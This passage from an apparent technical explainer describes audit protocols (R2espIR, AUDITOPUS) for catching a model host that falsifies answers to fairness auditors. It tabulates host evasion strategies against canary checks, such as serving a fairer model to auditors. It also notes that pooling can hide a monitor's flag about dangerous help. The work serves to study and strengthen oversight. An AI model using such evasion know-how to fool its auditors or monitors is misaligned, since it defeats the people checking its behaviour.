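answers. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a host might succeed with fewer.

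To catch false answers, the auditor includes some queries whose answers it already knows, for instance from the host's public service. Godinot and colleagues call these queries canaries. As with random re-runs, the chance that at least one of k canaries exposes the host is 1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ, where f is the fraction of answers the host falsifies and q is the probability that it fails to recognise a canary.

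Suppose the true disparity is 0.2 and the limit is 0.1. The auditor uses 4,000 queries from a candidate set of 20,000, with both groups equally represented, and has five canaries with q = 0.8:

| Host's strategy | False answers | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify only the known audit queries | 200 of 4,000 | Certain | 18% |
| Reduce the disparity of the hidden audit's candidate set to exactly 0.1 | 1,000 of 20,000 | About 50% | 18% |
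| Reduce it further, for a safe pass | 1,662 of 20,000 | At least 95% | 29% |

R2espIR therefore forces the host to choose between likely failure and a higher risk of exposure. A host willing to gamble is no easier to catch with canaries than before.

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on credit records, criminal records and social media posts. They used decision-tree models, so the results may not carry over fully to language models. A simulated host tried to hide half of its disparity. With R2espIR, the chance of exposure roughly doubled. In the best case, 50 canaries raised it from 68% to 90%, and in the worst, where one group made up only 8% of the candidates, from 1.5% to 2.8%. The chance rose because the safety margin was too large for the host to reach in any of the seven settings, so the researchers assumed the host would erase the whole disparity instead of half.

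Retrieving an answer takes little time and data. With a database of 128 kibibytes, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data. With 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These figures exclude the initial setup. For a language model, answering the extra candidates would take more computation than retrieving the answers. In the example, the model would have to answer 20,000 queries instead of 4,000.

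The host still knows the candidate set, so it could answer all 20,000 queries with a fairer model and keep the unfair one for the public. Only the canaries would reveal this, and they work only if the auditor can obtain public answers without being recognised. With a language model, the auditor must also allow for random variation in the answers.

### Combining the two protocols

AUDITOPUS and R2espIR could offset some of each other's weaknesses, though neither paper tests them together. If all the auditors drew random samples from one candidate set, their honest estimates would be similar, and a simple median would stay close to them even if a minority of auditors lied. In the AUDITOPUS experiments, the median was about as accurate as AUDITOPUS when the auditors' data were nearly alike. If C named the entries behind its counts, A could also retrieve them and check the answers. However, the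 hospitals and employers would have to put their queries into a common set, which AUDITOPUS lets them avoid.

### Agreement on an estimate

Auditors who use AUDITOPUS don't need identical records. They receive counts through their neighbours, so one auditor may receive two rounds separately while another receives them together. The two may then assign different weights and reach slightly different estimates. These differences hardly matter for a disparity of −0.23, and the regulator smooths them out by taking the median. The auditors can also exchange their counts without going through the host, so the host has no shared record to fork.

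Pooling can hide a flag, such as B's finding that the model once gave dangerous help, because a single result barely changes a pooled rate and may not change a median at all. A can't make up for a missing flag by collecting more reports from others. Monitors can therefore pool statistics with a protocol like AUDITOPUS, but they still need a common record for individual findings and approvals.
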